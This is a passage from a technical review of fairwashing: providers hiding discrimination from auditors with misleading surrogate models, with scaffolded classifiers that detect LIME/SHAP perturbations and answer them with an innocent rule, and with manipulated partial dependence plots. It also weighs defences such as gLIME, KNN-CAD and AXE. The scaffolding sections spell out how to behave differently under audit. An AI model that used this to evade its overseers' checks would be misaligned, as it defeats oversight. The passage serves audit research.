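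A provider can also lower the divergence by sacrificing fidelity. The fourth surrogate in the lender's table has no gap and a divergence of 0.05, but its predictions differ from the model's for more than a quarter of the applicants. An auditor therefore needs to set a minimum fidelity as well as a maximum divergence. The minimum fidelity is harder to enforce on data such as COMPAS, where simple surrogates often have low fidelity anyway. The surrogates in the AdaBoost test had fidelities between 0.66 and 0.85.

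If the provider had to keep T and F exactly equal across groups, it could not remove the gap with a useful surrogate. The surrogate's gap would be (T − F) · Δ, which is zero only if T equals F. A surrogate with T equal to F would approve people at the same rate whether the black box had approved or refused them, so it would explain nothing about the black box's decisions.

*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) identifies a more general weakness. If a provider knows which answers an auditor will accept as honest, it can choose a set of them that looks fair. The paper gives FRAUD-Detect as an example, because its standard of comparison comes from the provider's own model. It suggests that the auditor check the provider's answers against a private dataset with known correct outcomes, and suspect manipulation if there are too many errors.

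This approach was tested in four settings, with the auditor given up to 5,000 examples. The gap a provider could hide fell to zero in only one setting, recognising smiles in photographs. Honest models perform similarly on that easy task, so the auditor can set a strict limit on errors. Predicting who will repay a loan is probably closer to the harder tasks, where some manipulation remained undetectable.

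### Why not measure the gap directly?

FRAUD-Detect requires each complainant's decision and gender. An auditor with this information can count the approvals to calculate the black box's parity gap, then query the surrogate to calculate the surrogate's gap. If the black box's gap is 0.20 and the surrogate's is zero, the surrogate is misleading, and the auditor hardly needs to calculate a divergence to detect this. *What will it take to generate fairness-preserving explanations?* (2021) proposes this kind of comparison as a test of whether a surrogate preserves a model's fairness properties.

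Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, prove that if wrongful approvals count as +1 and wrongful refusals as −1, the difference between the two gaps equals the difference between the groups' average errors. In the third row of the lender's table, the average error is −0.10 for men and +0.10 for women, and the difference of 0.20 equals the gap that the surrogate hides.

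Shamsabadi and colleagues rightly reply that a difference between the gaps doesn't prove fairwashing, because ordinary design choices can also cause one. But the auditor can estimate how large a difference to expect without fairwashing. A surrogate with a fidelity of 0.86 and equal error rates (T = 0.86 and F = 0.14) would show a gap of about 0.14. If the lender's surrogate has the same fidelity but shows no gap, that is about as suspicious as a divergence of 0.23. Comparing the gaps directly also shows whether the surrogate hides or exaggerates discrimination.

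A better argument for the detector is that complainants are not a random sample. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), a paper on third-party audits, notes that complaints can be a valuable signal of harm but that voluntary reporting can be unreliable and biased. People who were refused a loan have more reason to complain than people who got one, and this can distort the gap.

Suppose the lender has 1,000 male and 1,000 female applicants and approves 60% of the men and 40% of the women. Everyone who was refused joins the suing group, along with one in ten of those approved. The group then contains 400 refused and 60 approved men, and 600 refused and 40 approved women. Its approval rates are 13% for men and 6% for women, a gap of 7 percentage points instead of the 20 among all applicants.

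T and F don't have this problem, because each compares only people who received the same decision. If a surrogate wrongly approves 20% of all refused women, it should also wrongly approve about 20% of the refused women who complain. The third surrogate in the lender's table would still have a divergence of 0.23 in this distorted group.

This advantage depends on several conditions:

- Among people with the same decision and gender, complaining must be unrelated to the surrogate's errors. If refused women with high incomes were especially likely to complain, and the surrogate tended to approve them, F would be too high.
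- Some of the complainants in each group must have been approved, or the auditor can't calculate T. The imaginary bank of Wilhelm and Zweig, which never lends to ogres, would have no T for ogres even if every customer joined.
- The provider must not have fitted the surrogate to the complainants. If it did, it only had to hide a gap of 0.07 and would leave a fainter trace.

The experiments don't show whether the detector helps in practice when complainants are self-selected, because the researchers drew their suing groups at random and fitted the surrogates to those same groups.

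Complaints can also provide evidence of discrimination without a surrogate. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (2025) proposes public databases where people report bad experiences with an algorithm, and a method for finding groups that suffer disproportionate harm. On mortgage decisions, the method correctly identified such groups from a fairly small number of reports.

If an auditor can obtain decisions for a random sample of all applicants, measuring the gap directly is simpler and more informative than using FRAUD-Detect. However, *Fairness Auditing* (Verma, Manisha and Gujar, 2026) shows that when the sample is limited, the provider can still change its decisions about everyone outside it.

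### What a flag says about intent

Surrogates often fit one group better than another even when no one is trying to hide anything. Balagopalan and colleagues trained ordinary surrogates on four datasets. The average difference in fidelity between groups reached 7.4 percentage points, for a decision tree that explained a neural network's predictions of which law students would pass the bar exam. Giving each group equal weight in the surrogate's training data did not reliably reduce the difference.

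The differences in fidelity tended to be larger when the black box was less fair. After the researchers retrained the bar-exam model to reduce its parity gap, the difference fell from 7.4 points to 0.8. This makes fairwashing harder to detect, because auditors are most likely to investigate unfair models, and honest explanations of those models may also have the largest differences.

In *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation*, Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues (2024) ran LIME on simulated data and the Adult Income dataset to find what causes disparities in explanations. Explanations became more unequal when the training data covered only part of the disadvantaged group, when a feature predicted the outcome differently in each group, and when the model lacked a relevant feature. The effects were stronger for neural networks than for linear models. All three conditions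 can occur at a lender that isn't trying to deceive anyone.

Chance adds to the problem when there are few complainants. Random variation alone would give the honest surrogate in the lender's table an average divergence of about 0.04 in groups of 200 applicants, and more in smaller groups.

Shamsabadi and colleagues recommend setting the threshold just above the irreducible part of the gap, so that the detector flags only malicious fairwashing. But the gap and the divergence are on different scales; the lender's honest surrogate, for example, hides 0.04 of the gap but has a divergence of zero. Shamsabadi and colleagues also favour a higher threshold because they assume that the legal consequences make a false accusation worse than a missed case. On COMPAS, however, a threshold of 0.2 let the provider hide the entire gap.

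A more defensible threshold would be based on how honest providers behave. Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues (2023) do this for a different check in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*. Their auditor compares the answers a company gives regulators with those it gives ordinary users. Some mismatches are innocent, because the auditor has to guess users' gender from their names. The auditor estimates the rate of innocent mismatches from independent data and sets the threshold so that they would wrongly accuse an honest company only 5% of the time. In a simulation on Adult Income, 127 comparisons were enough to detect the manipulation 70% of the time.

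An auditor could adapt this to surrogates by training many honest ones on the complainants' decisions and recording their divergences. If the provider's surrogate had a higher divergence than 95% of them, the auditor would have good grounds to demand an explanation. The auditor would still not know whether the provider had deliberately hidden discrimination or just used an unusual method.

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues also judge separately whether a company is unfair and whether it is manipulative, since the two call for different legal responses. For surrogates, the better evidence of manipulation would be a record of how many candidates the provider generated and why it chose the one it presented. Similarly, Hinns and colleagues recommend reproducible and standardised procedures for counterfactual explanations because selective explanations are so difficult to detect afterwards.

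### Surrogates that give the right answers for the wrong reasons

FRAUD-Detect can't catch a surrogate that always agrees with the black box but replaces gender with an acceptable feature. The surrogate's agreement rate is 100% in both groups, so the divergence between them is zero.

*Guarantee Regions for Local Explanations* (2024) offers a check for linear surrogates that explain a single decision. The check draws a box around the applicant within which the surrogate stays faithful to the black box. If the surrogate gives a feature no weight and the black box also ignores it, the box should extend far along that feature, because changing it affects neither model. If the black box does use the feature, the surrogate soon becomes wrong as the feature changes, so the box has to be small.

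In the paper's experiments, dishonest explanations had much smaller boxes than honest ones on every dataset, although one honest explanation also had a small box. The check can expose a false claim about gender even if the surrogate is accurate for real applicants. But unlike FRAUD-Detect, it requires the auditor to query the black box about altered versions of the applicant and to get the same answers that a real applicant would.

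## Classifiers that behave differently on the explainer's artificial inputs

An auditor who distrusts the provider's surrogate can run LIME or SHAP on the black box instead. Because the auditor sends the queries and calculates the attributions, the provider can't falsify the explanation directly. But most of the queries describe people who don't exist. A provider who can recognise these queries can have the model apply a harmless rule to them while still discriminating against real applicants.

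Slack and colleagues call this technique **scaffolding** because it builds a structure around a biased classifier without changing the classifier. In their scenario, a company must let customers and regulators query its model before deploying it, and they are unlikely to approve the model if they detect bias.

### How scaffolding works

A scaffolded classifier, e, combines a biased rule f, an innocent rule ψ and a recogniser that decides which of the two to apply:

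e(x) = f(x) if x comes from the distribution of real cases

e(x) = ψ(x) otherwise

At the lender, f might approve men and refuse women, while ψ approves anyone whose repayments would take less than a third of their income. The lender's classifier is meant to apply f to every real applicant and ψ to every artificial one.

Artificial inputs are often easy to recognise. LIME's random noise may create an applicant aged 34.7 with 1.6 children. SHAP's substitutions from its background sample may create a 22-year-old with 30 years at the same employer. Real cases occupy only part of the space of possible inputs, a region called the data manifold, and inputs like these lie outside it. Slack and colleagues reduced the records of COMPAS defendants and LIME's altered copies to two dimensions and plotted both. Even in this crude plot, the copies were distributed very differently from the real records.

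The provider trains the recogniser in three steps:

1. It takes a sample of real cases and labels them as real.
2. It alters these cases in the same way as LIME or SHAP and labels the copies as artificial, except for any copy that is identical to a real case.
3. It trains an ordinary classifier to predict the labels. The researchers used a random forest with 100 trees.

None of this requires knowledge of how f works, so the provider can put the same scaffolding around any model.

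The effect on the explanation follows from the objective that LIME and SHAP share. If the recogniser identifies every altered copy, all the outputs in that objective come from ψ, and the auditor's software fits its linear model g by minimising

Σ [ψ(x′) − g(x′)]² · π_x(x′) + Ω(g)

The biased rule f no longer appears in the sum, so the software finds the best linear description of ψ near the applicant. The auditor then reads that description as the reason for a decision that f made. *Rule of Thumb* (Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues, 2026) reports that, by default, LIME uses 5,000 copies for each explanation and SHAP uses 500. Using more wouldn't help, because ψ would handle the additional copies too.

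### Hiding rules that use only race or gender

Slack and colleagues tested scaffolding on blatantly discriminatory rules that considered only race or gender. Their COMPAS rule labelled every Black defendant high-risk and everyone else low-risk. They also used German Credit, with gender as the sensitive attribute, and Communities and Crime, a dataset on 1,994 US communities, with the white share of the population as the sensitive attribute. The task in Communities and Crime is to predict whether a community's violent crime rate is above the median.

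The innocent rules used decoys, which are features that the researchers wanted the explanation to show as the basis for the predictions. For COMPAS and Communities and Crime, the researchers added an artificial feature uncorrelated with race, and ψ used only that feature. For German Credit, ψ used an existing feature, the loan rate as a percentage of income. The researchers also tried two artificial decoys at once on the first two datasets, where ψ predicted 1 if exactly one of the decoys was 1.

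They built the classifiers on 90% of each dataset and explained their predictions for the other 10%. The table shows how often the disguise kept the sensitive attribute from ranking first among the features.

| Dataset | LIME, one decoy | SHAP, one decoy | SHAP, two decoys |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 100% | 84% | 67% |
| Communities and Crime | 100% | 100% | 71% |
| German Credit | 91% | 85% | Not tested |

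With LIME, the sensitive attribute ranked second or third about as often as any other feature.

The paper gives the LIME attributions for one COMPAS defendant. Before the attack, race had an attribution of −0.42 and the decoy had 0. Afterwards, race had 0 and the decoy had 0.42. The other features averaged 0 both times. The attribution moved from one feature to the other almost unchanged because ψ is the same kind of rule as f, applied to a different feature. LIME worked correctly both times, but after the attack it was describing ψ.

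Rawal and colleagues repeated the attack on the same datasets and got similar results for LIME, which ranked the sensitive attribute first in at most 0.3% of its explanations with either one or two decoys. With one decoy, SHAP ranked it first in 0% to 4% of explanations.

The artificial decoys make these tests somewhat unrealistic, because an auditor would probably be suspicious if a meaningless feature determined every decision. The German Credit result is more worrying. A lender has an obvious reason to consider the cost of a loan relative to income, so an explanation based on it would look normal.

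### How accurate the recogniser has to be

The recogniser doesn't have to be perfect. Slack and colleagues trained many recognisers of varying quality on COMPAS and measured them by their F1 score, which combines the share of artificial inputs that the recogniser catches with the share of inputs it flags that are actually artificial. A perfect recogniser scores 1.

LIME continued to rank race first until the recogniser was fairly accurate, but became very vulnerable once the recogniser's F1 score exceeded 0.8. SHAP began to fail at a score of about 0.45, but gradually, and hiding race completely required a very accurate recogniser. Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025), in *SHLIME*, replicated the experiment and found the same pattern, with LIME changing sharply above 0.75 and SHAP changing gradually from about 0.5.

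A simple calculation helps explain why LIME fails so suddenly. Suppose the recogniser misses a random share m of the copies, so that f handles those and ψ handles the rest. The linear fit then produces a weighted average of the two explanations:

attribution = m · (attribution under f) + (1 − m) · (attribution under ψ)

For the COMPAS defendant above, race would get −0.42 · m and the decoy 0.42 · (1 − m). If the recogniser misses 60% of the copies, race gets −0.25 and the decoy 0.17, so race still ranks first. If it misses 40%, the two sizes are reversed and the decoy ranks first. For every defendant, the ranking changes when the recogniser catches about half the copies. With no false alarms, such a recogniser would have an F1 score of 0.67. The observed threshold is a little higher, perhaps because LIME gives more weight to copies close to the real person, which are also the hardest to recognise.

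The formula also suggests that subtler discrimination is easier to hide. If gender had only a small attribution under f, even a mediocre recogniser would reduce it to almost nothing.

LIME's copies may be especially easy to detect. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2024) suggest in *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning* that many can be identified by values such as non-integer ages. SHAP's copies contain fewer such clues because SHAP takes the replacement values from a background sample.

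Changing an explainer's settings did little to protect it. The attack on LIME worked equally well with a different measure of distance and with much narrower or slightly wider neighbourhoods around the person. The researchers had built their attack on SHAP for a background sample summarised by 10 typical cases, but it worked as well with 5 or 15. Setting every background value to zero made this attack more effective.

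Changing the explainer itself made more difference. Classifiers designed to fool LIME didn't fool SHAP, and those designed to fool SHAP had mixed success against LIME. The provider therefore benefits from knowing which method the auditor will use. In finance, the provider may be able to guess, because Shapley-based explanations are common there.

### Why SHAP is harder to fool

SHAP's attributions must add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the average score over the background sample. Slack and colleagues blame this rule for the weaker results with two decoys, because SHAP tends to spread the total over several features when no single feature explains it.

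Suppose the lender's biased rule approves only men, and half the background sample are men. The innocent rule approves only people whose decoy is 1, who also make up half the sample. A woman whose decoy is 0 applies, and both rules refuse her. Her score is 0 and the sample's average score is 0.50, so her attributions must sum to −0.50.

If the recogniser misses 40% of the copies at random, gender receives 40% of this total and the decoy receives 60%. With two decoys, ψ approves people for whom exactly one decoy is 1. Knowing only one decoy's value doesn't help predict ψ's decision, so SHAP divides the 60% equally between them.

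| | Gender | First decoy | Second decoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One decoy | −0.20 | −0.30 | None |
| Two decoys | −0.20 | −0.15 | −0.15 |

Gender has the same attribution in both rows, but it ranks first in the second row because the decoys' attribution is split between two features. Adding a second decoy therefore makes the disguise worse unless the recogniser is accurate. If the recogniser missed only 10% of the copies, gender would get −0.05 and each of the two decoys about −0.23.

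This may be why the weakness didn't appear consistently in the 2026 replication. Rawal and colleagues found that, with two decoys, SHAP ranked race first for 35% of COMPAS defendants, close to the 33% in the original experiment. But on Communities and Crime the figure was only 1%, compared with 29% originally. A provider who wanted to fool SHAP could also use just one decoy, since the provider chooses the number.

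The sum rule has another effect when f and ψ disagree about the real applicant. Suppose the woman's single decoy is 1, so that ψ would have approved her, and the recogniser catches every copy. On the copies, the decoy appears to raise her score by 0.50, but f refused her, so the attributions must still sum to −0.50. SHAP spreads the difference of −1 equally over all the features. With ten features, the decoy gets 0.40 and each of the others, including gender, gets −0.10. Gender therefore has some weight, but no more than features that neither rule uses. Similarly, in an example in the original paper, SHAP gave race a much smaller attribution after the attack, but not zero.

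To fool SHAP, the provider must also give up some of the discrimination. SHAP's copies look more like real people, so the recogniser makes more mistakes, including sending some real people to ψ. The classifiers designed to fool LIME made the same decision as f for every real case in the test data. Those designed to fool SHAP agreed with f in 91% of cases on COMPAS, 80% on German Credit and 75% on Communities and Crime.

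Disguising a lender's discriminatory rule could weaken it considerably. Suppose the original rule approves all men and no women, which gives a parity gap of 1. If the disguised version made a different decision for 20% of each group, it would approve 80% of men and 20% of women, and the gap would fall to 0.60. The model would still discriminate severely, but a lender that wanted to reject every woman would not fully succeed.

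### What the auditor can still see

Scaffolding doesn't change the outcomes of real applicants whom the recogniser correctly identifies as real, so an auditor with a representative sample of real decisions could still measure the parity gap. Scaffolding mainly hides the cause of the gap and would be most effective against an auditor who relies only on the attributions.

Checking the quality of the attributions may not help either. One common test alters the features that an explanation calls important and measures how much the model's output changes. Another alters the supposedly unimportant features and checks that the output stays about the same. Both tests use artificial inputs, so ψ can influence them too. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) applied both tests to scaffolded classifiers, comparing explanations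 that correctly named the sensitive attribute with ones that named a decoy. In half the comparisons, the tests did not score the correct explanation higher. Some proposed defences avoid this problem by using only real cases, while others try to make the artificial inputs more realistic.

### Partial dependence plots in insurance

Other explanations have the same weakness. A **partial dependence plot** shows how a model's average prediction changes with one feature, such as a driver's age. To calculate the point for age 20, the auditor changes everyone's age to 20, leaves their other features alone and averages the model's predictions:

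PD(20) = (1/n) · Σ f(age = 20, other features of person i)

The auditor repeats this for other ages and joins the points into a curve. If the curve is flat, age seems not to matter. But the calculation also turns a 60-year-old who has held a licence for 40 years into a 20-year-old who has held one for 40 years. Huang and Hooker give a similar example of a young age paired with decades of driving history.

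Xin and colleagues exploited such combinations on French car insurance data with about 100,000 records. Unlike the hand-written rules in the scaffolding experiments, their black box was a model trained to predict the number of claims from 14 features. Their modified model has the form

a(x) = (1 − c(x)) · f(x) + c(x) · g(x)

where c(x) is 1 if the recogniser considers a record artificial and 0 otherwise. The original model f handles the records that look real, and g handles the others.

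To train the recogniser, the researchers created 30 artificial records for each real one by drawing every feature separately from values in the data. Each value was realistic by itself, so the recogniser had to learn which combinations were unlikely. This was harder than spotting a single unrealistic value, such as an age of 34.7, but the 0.92 correlation between drivers' ages and the ages of their licences helped.

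The function g isn't an innocent rule like ψ. It produces whatever prediction is needed to bring the average to the level that the provider wants. If the recogniser flags a share λ of the altered records, and f's average prediction for the rest is ρ, then g must predict

(target − (1 − λ) · ρ) / λ

Suppose the insurer wants a flat curve at 0.12 claims a year. After the auditor sets everyone's age to 20, the recogniser flags 70% of the records, and f predicts an average of 0.19 claims for the other 30%. If g predicts 0.09 for the flagged records, the overall average is 0.3 · 0.19 + 0.7 · 0.09 = 0.12. The insurer can repeat this calculation for every age to produce almost any curve.

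This can produce absurd predictions if the recogniser flags too few records. With only 30% flagged, g would have to predict about −0.04 claims a year. Xin and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. An auditor who looked at individual predictions instead of the average might notice the implausible ones.

The attack made the curves for driver's age and vehicle value almost flat, and the researchers report that the model kept nearly all its original predictions. Flagging more records makes the curves easier to control but also catches more real customers. People with unusual histories, such as a 60-year-old who has just learned to drive, are most at risk of receiving a prediction that the insurer designed only to balance an average.

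The attack works better with strong correlations but doesn't require them. On COMPAS, where age's correlation with any other feature was at most 0.58 in absolute value, the same method flattened the curves for age and race. In a simulation with six features and a correlation of only 0.3 between each pair, the attack hid the effect of a relevant feature and made an irrelevant one appear to have a strong effect, while keeping 92% of the original predictions. The attack would fail if the targeted feature were completely independent of the others, because changing it would never create an unrealistic combination.

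Regulators ask for these plots. According to Xin and colleagues, the US National Association of Insurance Commissioners says in its guidance that insurers using tree-based models should provide plots of how each feature relates to the prediction. Huang and Hooker call the danger "interpretability arbitrage", in which a company gives its regulators a satisfactory explanation without changing its decisions.

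The attack assumes that regulators can't inspect the model's code. If they could, a component that detects artificial inputs would be strong evidence of intent, since it is hard to see why an honest insurer would switch to predictions designed to flatten a plot. But the researchers mention that a provider could instead train a single model to reproduce the altered predictions. The provider would have less control over the curve, but inspectors would have no separate detector to find.

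A misleading plot is much weaker evidence of intent, because the same problem affects honest models. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) explains that when features are correlated, methods that change one feature by itself can be highly misleading, because the model must then make predictions far from its training data. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, likewise consider feature importance measures flawed if they shuffle values without regard to such correlations. An honest insurer's model also has to make a prediction for the 20-year-old who has held a licence for 40 years, even though its training data contains no such driver to learn from.

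## Defences for explainers that rely on artificial inputs

Scaffolding fails if the provider can't tell an explainer's artificial inputs from real applicants, or if the auditor notices that the model treats the two differently. Researchers have built defences on both ideas, and other defences combine explainers or check explanations against decisions about real people. A defence is much less useful if it stops working once the provider knows about it, but few of the experiments tested for this.

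### More realistic artificial inputs

Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja (2021), in *Better sampling in explanation methods can prevent dieselgate-like deception*, try to prevent the unlikely combinations that reveal SHAP's copies as artificial, such as a large house with a very low price. They use a data generator, which learns from the training data how features go together and produces new cases with similar combinations, so a large house would usually get a high price. They put three generators into LIME and SHAP and called the resulting methods gLIME and gSHAP. The most effective generator grows random decision trees on the training data. To create a new case, it follows a path down one tree, picks values that fit each branch, and fills in the remaining features from the training cases at the end of the path. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) mentions a similar defence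 by Saito and colleagues, who used a neural network to give LIME more realistic samples.

Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja then repeated the attacks of Slack and colleagues. Some simulated providers trained the recogniser on ordinary LIME or SHAP copies. Others knew about the defence and trained the recogniser on copies from the same generator the defence used. The table shows how often the explanation correctly ranked race or gender first with the tree-based generator and one decoy. It includes IME, an older method that estimates Shapley values by averaging many direct substitutions instead of fitting a linear model.

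| Explainer | Recogniser trained on | COMPAS | German Credit | Communities and Crime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | LIME's copies | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| gLIME | LIME's copies | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| gLIME | gLIME's copies | 100% | 92% | 0% |
| SHAP | SHAP's copies | 43% | 10% | 18% |
| gSHAP | SHAP's copies | 93% | 28% | 24% |
| gSHAP | gSHAP's copies | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| IME | IME's copies | 77% | 67% | 8% |

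On two of the three datasets, gLIME resisted manipulation even by a provider who knew about it. gSHAP helped against a provider who didn't know about it, but an informed provider fooled it more often than it fooled ordinary SHAP. The researchers suggest that gSHAP is weaker because it still mixes the real person's features with generated ones, whereas gLIME uses complete generated people.

Every method did badly on Communities and Crime, which has 100 features, many of them percentages that must add up to 100. The researchers think the generators miss these constraints but a recogniser can learn them. This suggests the methods would also struggle with lending models that have thousands of features.

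More realistic copies make cheating less effective, because the recogniser sends more real people to the innocent rule. On COMPAS, the provider's model applied its biased rule to 98% of real defendants when the recogniser had to identify LIME's copies, but to only 54% when it had to identify gLIME's. For SHAP and gSHAP, the figures were 80% and 43%. gSHAP's result on COMPAS is therefore a little better than it looks, since it ranked race first for about 20% of all defendants but for 42% of those the biased rule judged.

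A cautious provider can exploit this trade-off. In one variation, the model used its biased rule only if the recogniser gave at least a 60% probability that the defendant was real. The biased rule then applied to 28% of defendants, and gLIME never ranked race first. If a lender did this with a biased rule that approved every man and no woman, and an innocent rule that treated both alike, its parity gap would fall from 1 to about 0.28, which is still larger than the 0.20 gap at the lender in the earlier examples.

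### Why correlated features become hard to separate

Keeping the queries close to real data also has a drawback for the auditor. The most direct method, conditional sampling, fills in absent features only with values from people who share the features that are present, which makes correlated features hard to tell apart.

Suppose that half of a lender's applicants are women, and that 90% of the women and 10% of the men work part-time. The lender refuses a woman who works part-time. Its model might refuse all women, or it might refuse all part-time workers. These are her attributions in each case:

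| Model | Sampling | Gender | Part-time work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses all women | Ordinary SHAP | −0.50 | 0 |
| Refuses all women | Conditional | −0.30 | −0.20 |
| Refuses all part-time workers | Ordinary SHAP | 0 | −0.50 |
| Refuses all part-time workers | Conditional | −0.20 | −0.30 |

In the second row, knowing only that she works part-time lowers her expected chance of approval from 0.50 to 0.10, because most part-time workers are women. Part-time work is therefore assigned part of the reduction, although the model never uses it. Gender is likewise assigned a part in the last row, where the model doesn't use gender. If the two features always went together, each would get −0.25 under either model, and the auditor couldn't tell which model the lender used.

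Ghalebikesabi, Ter-Minassian and colleagues (2021), in *On Locality of Local Explanation Models*, call conditional sampling controversial for this reason. They propose Neighbourhood SHAP, which weights people in the background sample by their similarity to the applicant. The weight is exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance from the applicant and the auditor chooses σ. A very large σ gives ordinary SHAP. A smaller σ keeps more of the queries near real data, which the researchers found made the attributions more robust to scaffolding.

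However, all the attributions shrink towards zero as σ falls, because the method then compares the applicant only with people almost identical to her. If a difference in gender adds 1 to D² and σ² is 0.5, a man gets only 0.14 times the weight of an otherwise identical woman. For a rule that approves only men, gender's attribution would then fall from −0.50 to about −0.12, assuming that gender is unrelated to the other features. Gender would still rank first, but an auditor looking at the size of its attribution could easily underestimate the bias. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues recommend rescaling the attributions before comparing them with those from ordinary SHAP.

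### Discarding suspicious answers

An auditor can also keep LIME's or SHAP's usual copies and check whether the model's answers about them fit its answers about similar real people. Carmichael and Scheirer (2022), in *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers*, do this with a method called KNN-CAD:

1. The auditor collects real cases and queries the black box about them.
2. For each new input, the auditor finds the 15 most similar real cases. Some received the same answer as the new input, and some the other answer.
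3. The auditor measures the distance to the farthest case in each group and calculates a score:

d_other / (d_other + d_same)

A low score means the answer is unusual for this kind of person. Suppose the model approves an artificial applicant whose farthest approved neighbour is at distance 4 and whose farthest refused neighbour is at distance 1. The score is 1/(1 + 4), or 0.20. The score is 1 if all 15 neighbours received the same answer as the new input, and 0 if none did.

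Carmichael and Scheirer use these scores in two ways. CAD-Detect measures how much lower the explainer's copies score than real cases by comparing the areas under the two cumulative distributions of scores. This is equivalent to subtracting the copies' average score from the real cases' average. A scaffolded model should show a large difference, because its innocent rule gives answers that don't fit its real decisions. CAD-Defend discards every copy that scores below a threshold and generates replacements until the explainer has enough.

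They tested both on the three datasets that Slack and colleagues used. The table shows the differences that CAD-Detect measured for biased models with and without a disguise.

| Dataset | LIME, no disguise | LIME, disguise | SHAP, no disguise | SHAP, disguise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 0.11 | 0.30 | −0.02 | 0.20–0.25 |
| German Credit | 0.07 | 0.18 | −0.05 | 0.12 |
| Communities and Crime | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.12–0.13 |

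For SHAP, any threshold between 0 and 0.12 caught every disguised model without a false alarm. For LIME, only thresholds between 0.11 and 0.12 did. That range is no wider than the typical variation between runs, and an auditor with a new dataset would have no way of knowing it. LIME's copies are so far from real data that even an undisguised model's outputs on them look unusual.

CAD-Defend repaired most of the explanations. The researchers measured the rank correlation between each explanation and the features the model used. For LIME on COMPAS with two decoys, scaffolding lowered the correlation from 0.31 to 0.10, and the defence restored it to 0.31. For LIME on Communities and Crime with one decoy, the defence raised the sensitive attribute only to second place, but CAD-Detect still flagged the model.

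Carmichael and Scheirer assume that the provider doesn't know which explainer the auditor uses or when the audit takes place. They consider a provider that notices a run of similar queries and answers them all with the innocent rule, and they suggest mixing queries about different people to prevent this. But they don't test a provider that uses the disguise only occasionally or designs it to defeat KNN-CAD. Such a provider could calculate the KNN-CAD scores itself and use the innocent rule only where the answer wouldn't stand out. This would weaken the disguise, but it isn't clear by how much.

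### Multiplying LIME by SHAP

Chauhan and colleagues combined the two explainers in SHLIME, which multiplies each feature's LIME value by its SHAP value. They hoped it would have both LIME's resistance to inaccurate recognisers and SHAP's more gradual decline. On COMPAS, SHLIME's accuracy stayed above 0.8 until the recogniser's F1 score reached about 0.75, and then declined gradually. LIME fails at about the same score, so the main improvement over LIME is the slower decline.

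Combining explanations by multiplication is risky because one fooled explainer can cancel out the other. Suppose a disguise fools LIME but not SHAP. LIME gives gender 0.02 and the decoy 0.42, while SHAP gives gender 0.40 and the decoy 0.03. The products are 0.008 for gender and 0.013 for the decoy, so the decoy ranks first. An auditor who read the two explanations side by side would see that SHAP ranked gender first and would have a reason to investigate. Multiplication also hides the direction of an effect, since two negative attributions have a positive product.

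Chauhan and colleagues acknowledge that they never trained a recogniser against SHLIME, so they can't compare it fairly with LIME and SHAP. They also didn't check how well it explains honest models. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that SHLIME would help in an audit.

### Scoring explanations on real decisions

AXE (Agnostic eXplanation Evaluation) avoids artificial inputs altogether. It doesn't produce explanations, but scores them by how well the features they call important predict the model's real decisions. An auditor calculates it as follows:

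1. Take the explanation of one person's decision and select its n most important features.
2. Find the k real people who are most similar to that person on those features alone.
3. Use the model's decisions about these people to predict its decision about that person.
4. Repeat this for everyone in the data. The AXE score is the share of correct predictions.

If a lender's model approves only men, an explanation that names gender leads the auditor to compare a woman with other women. The model refused all of them, so the auditor correctly predicts that it refused her too. An explanation that names a meaningless decoy leads the auditor to compare her with a mixture of men and women, whose outcomes do little to predict hers.

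*Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (2025), which introduced AXE, illustrates this with a simulated model that uses only one of two features. For a typical case, AXE gave the explanation that named the right feature a score of about 1 and the other about 0.5, however many neighbours it used. A test based on altered copies of the case couldn't distinguish the explanations until the alterations were large enough to change the model's answer, and by then many of the copies no longer resembled the data.

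In January 2026, Rawal and colleagues tested AXE on scaffolded models in ten set-ups, covering the three usual datasets and scaffolding designed to fool LIME or SHAP. Explanations that named the sensitive attribute scored between 0.955 and 1. Those that named a decoy scored between 0.68 and 0.765, so AXE scored the correct explanation higher in all ten set-ups.

Even so, the scores need a baseline. On German Credit, the decoy scored 0.68 and 0.69, but predicting approval for every applicant would do just as well, because the biased rule approves all men and 69% of the applicants in that dataset are men. At a lender where 95% of applicants were men, an equally uninformative explanation could score 0.95.

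Rawal and colleagues also wrote the competing explanations by hand, giving each a single important feature, instead of taking them from LIME or SHAP. The experiment shows that AXE can identify the true explanation when the auditor has both. In a real audit, LIME might supply only the false one, and the auditor would have to write the one that names gender. That is easy if the model uses gender alone, but much harder if it combines gender with many legitimate features.

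AXE has trouble with correlated features too. For the model that refuses all part-time workers, an explanation that named part-time work would score 1, but one that wrongly named gender would still score 0.90. A stronger correlation would narrow the difference.

The disguises in this test targeted LIME and SHAP, not AXE. But a provider who knew about AXE would have fewer options, because changing the model's outputs for artificial inputs does not affect the score. The provider would have to change decisions about real people or recognise the real records that the auditor submits.

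### The auditor's need for real data

All these defences depend on data that represents the people the model judges. AXE uses the model's own training data, and Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja trained their generators on the same records as the provider's recogniser. They argue that the law should give inspectors access to the training data of sensitive models. However, the provider would normally supply that data and could leave out inconvenient records.

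Carmichael and Scheirer instead expect the auditor to collect separate cases, which they admit can be expensive or difficult. Sample size may not be the main obstacle, since KNN-CAD worked almost as well with a tenth of the COMPAS data, but even a small sample has to include enough people from the group that may face discrimination. If it contained very few women, the 15 cases most similar to a female applicant might nearly all be men whom the lender had approved. CAD-Defend would then treat a biased refusal as abnormal and an innocent approval as normal, so it would discard the answers that reveal the discrimination.

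## Retraining a model to change its explanations but not its decisions

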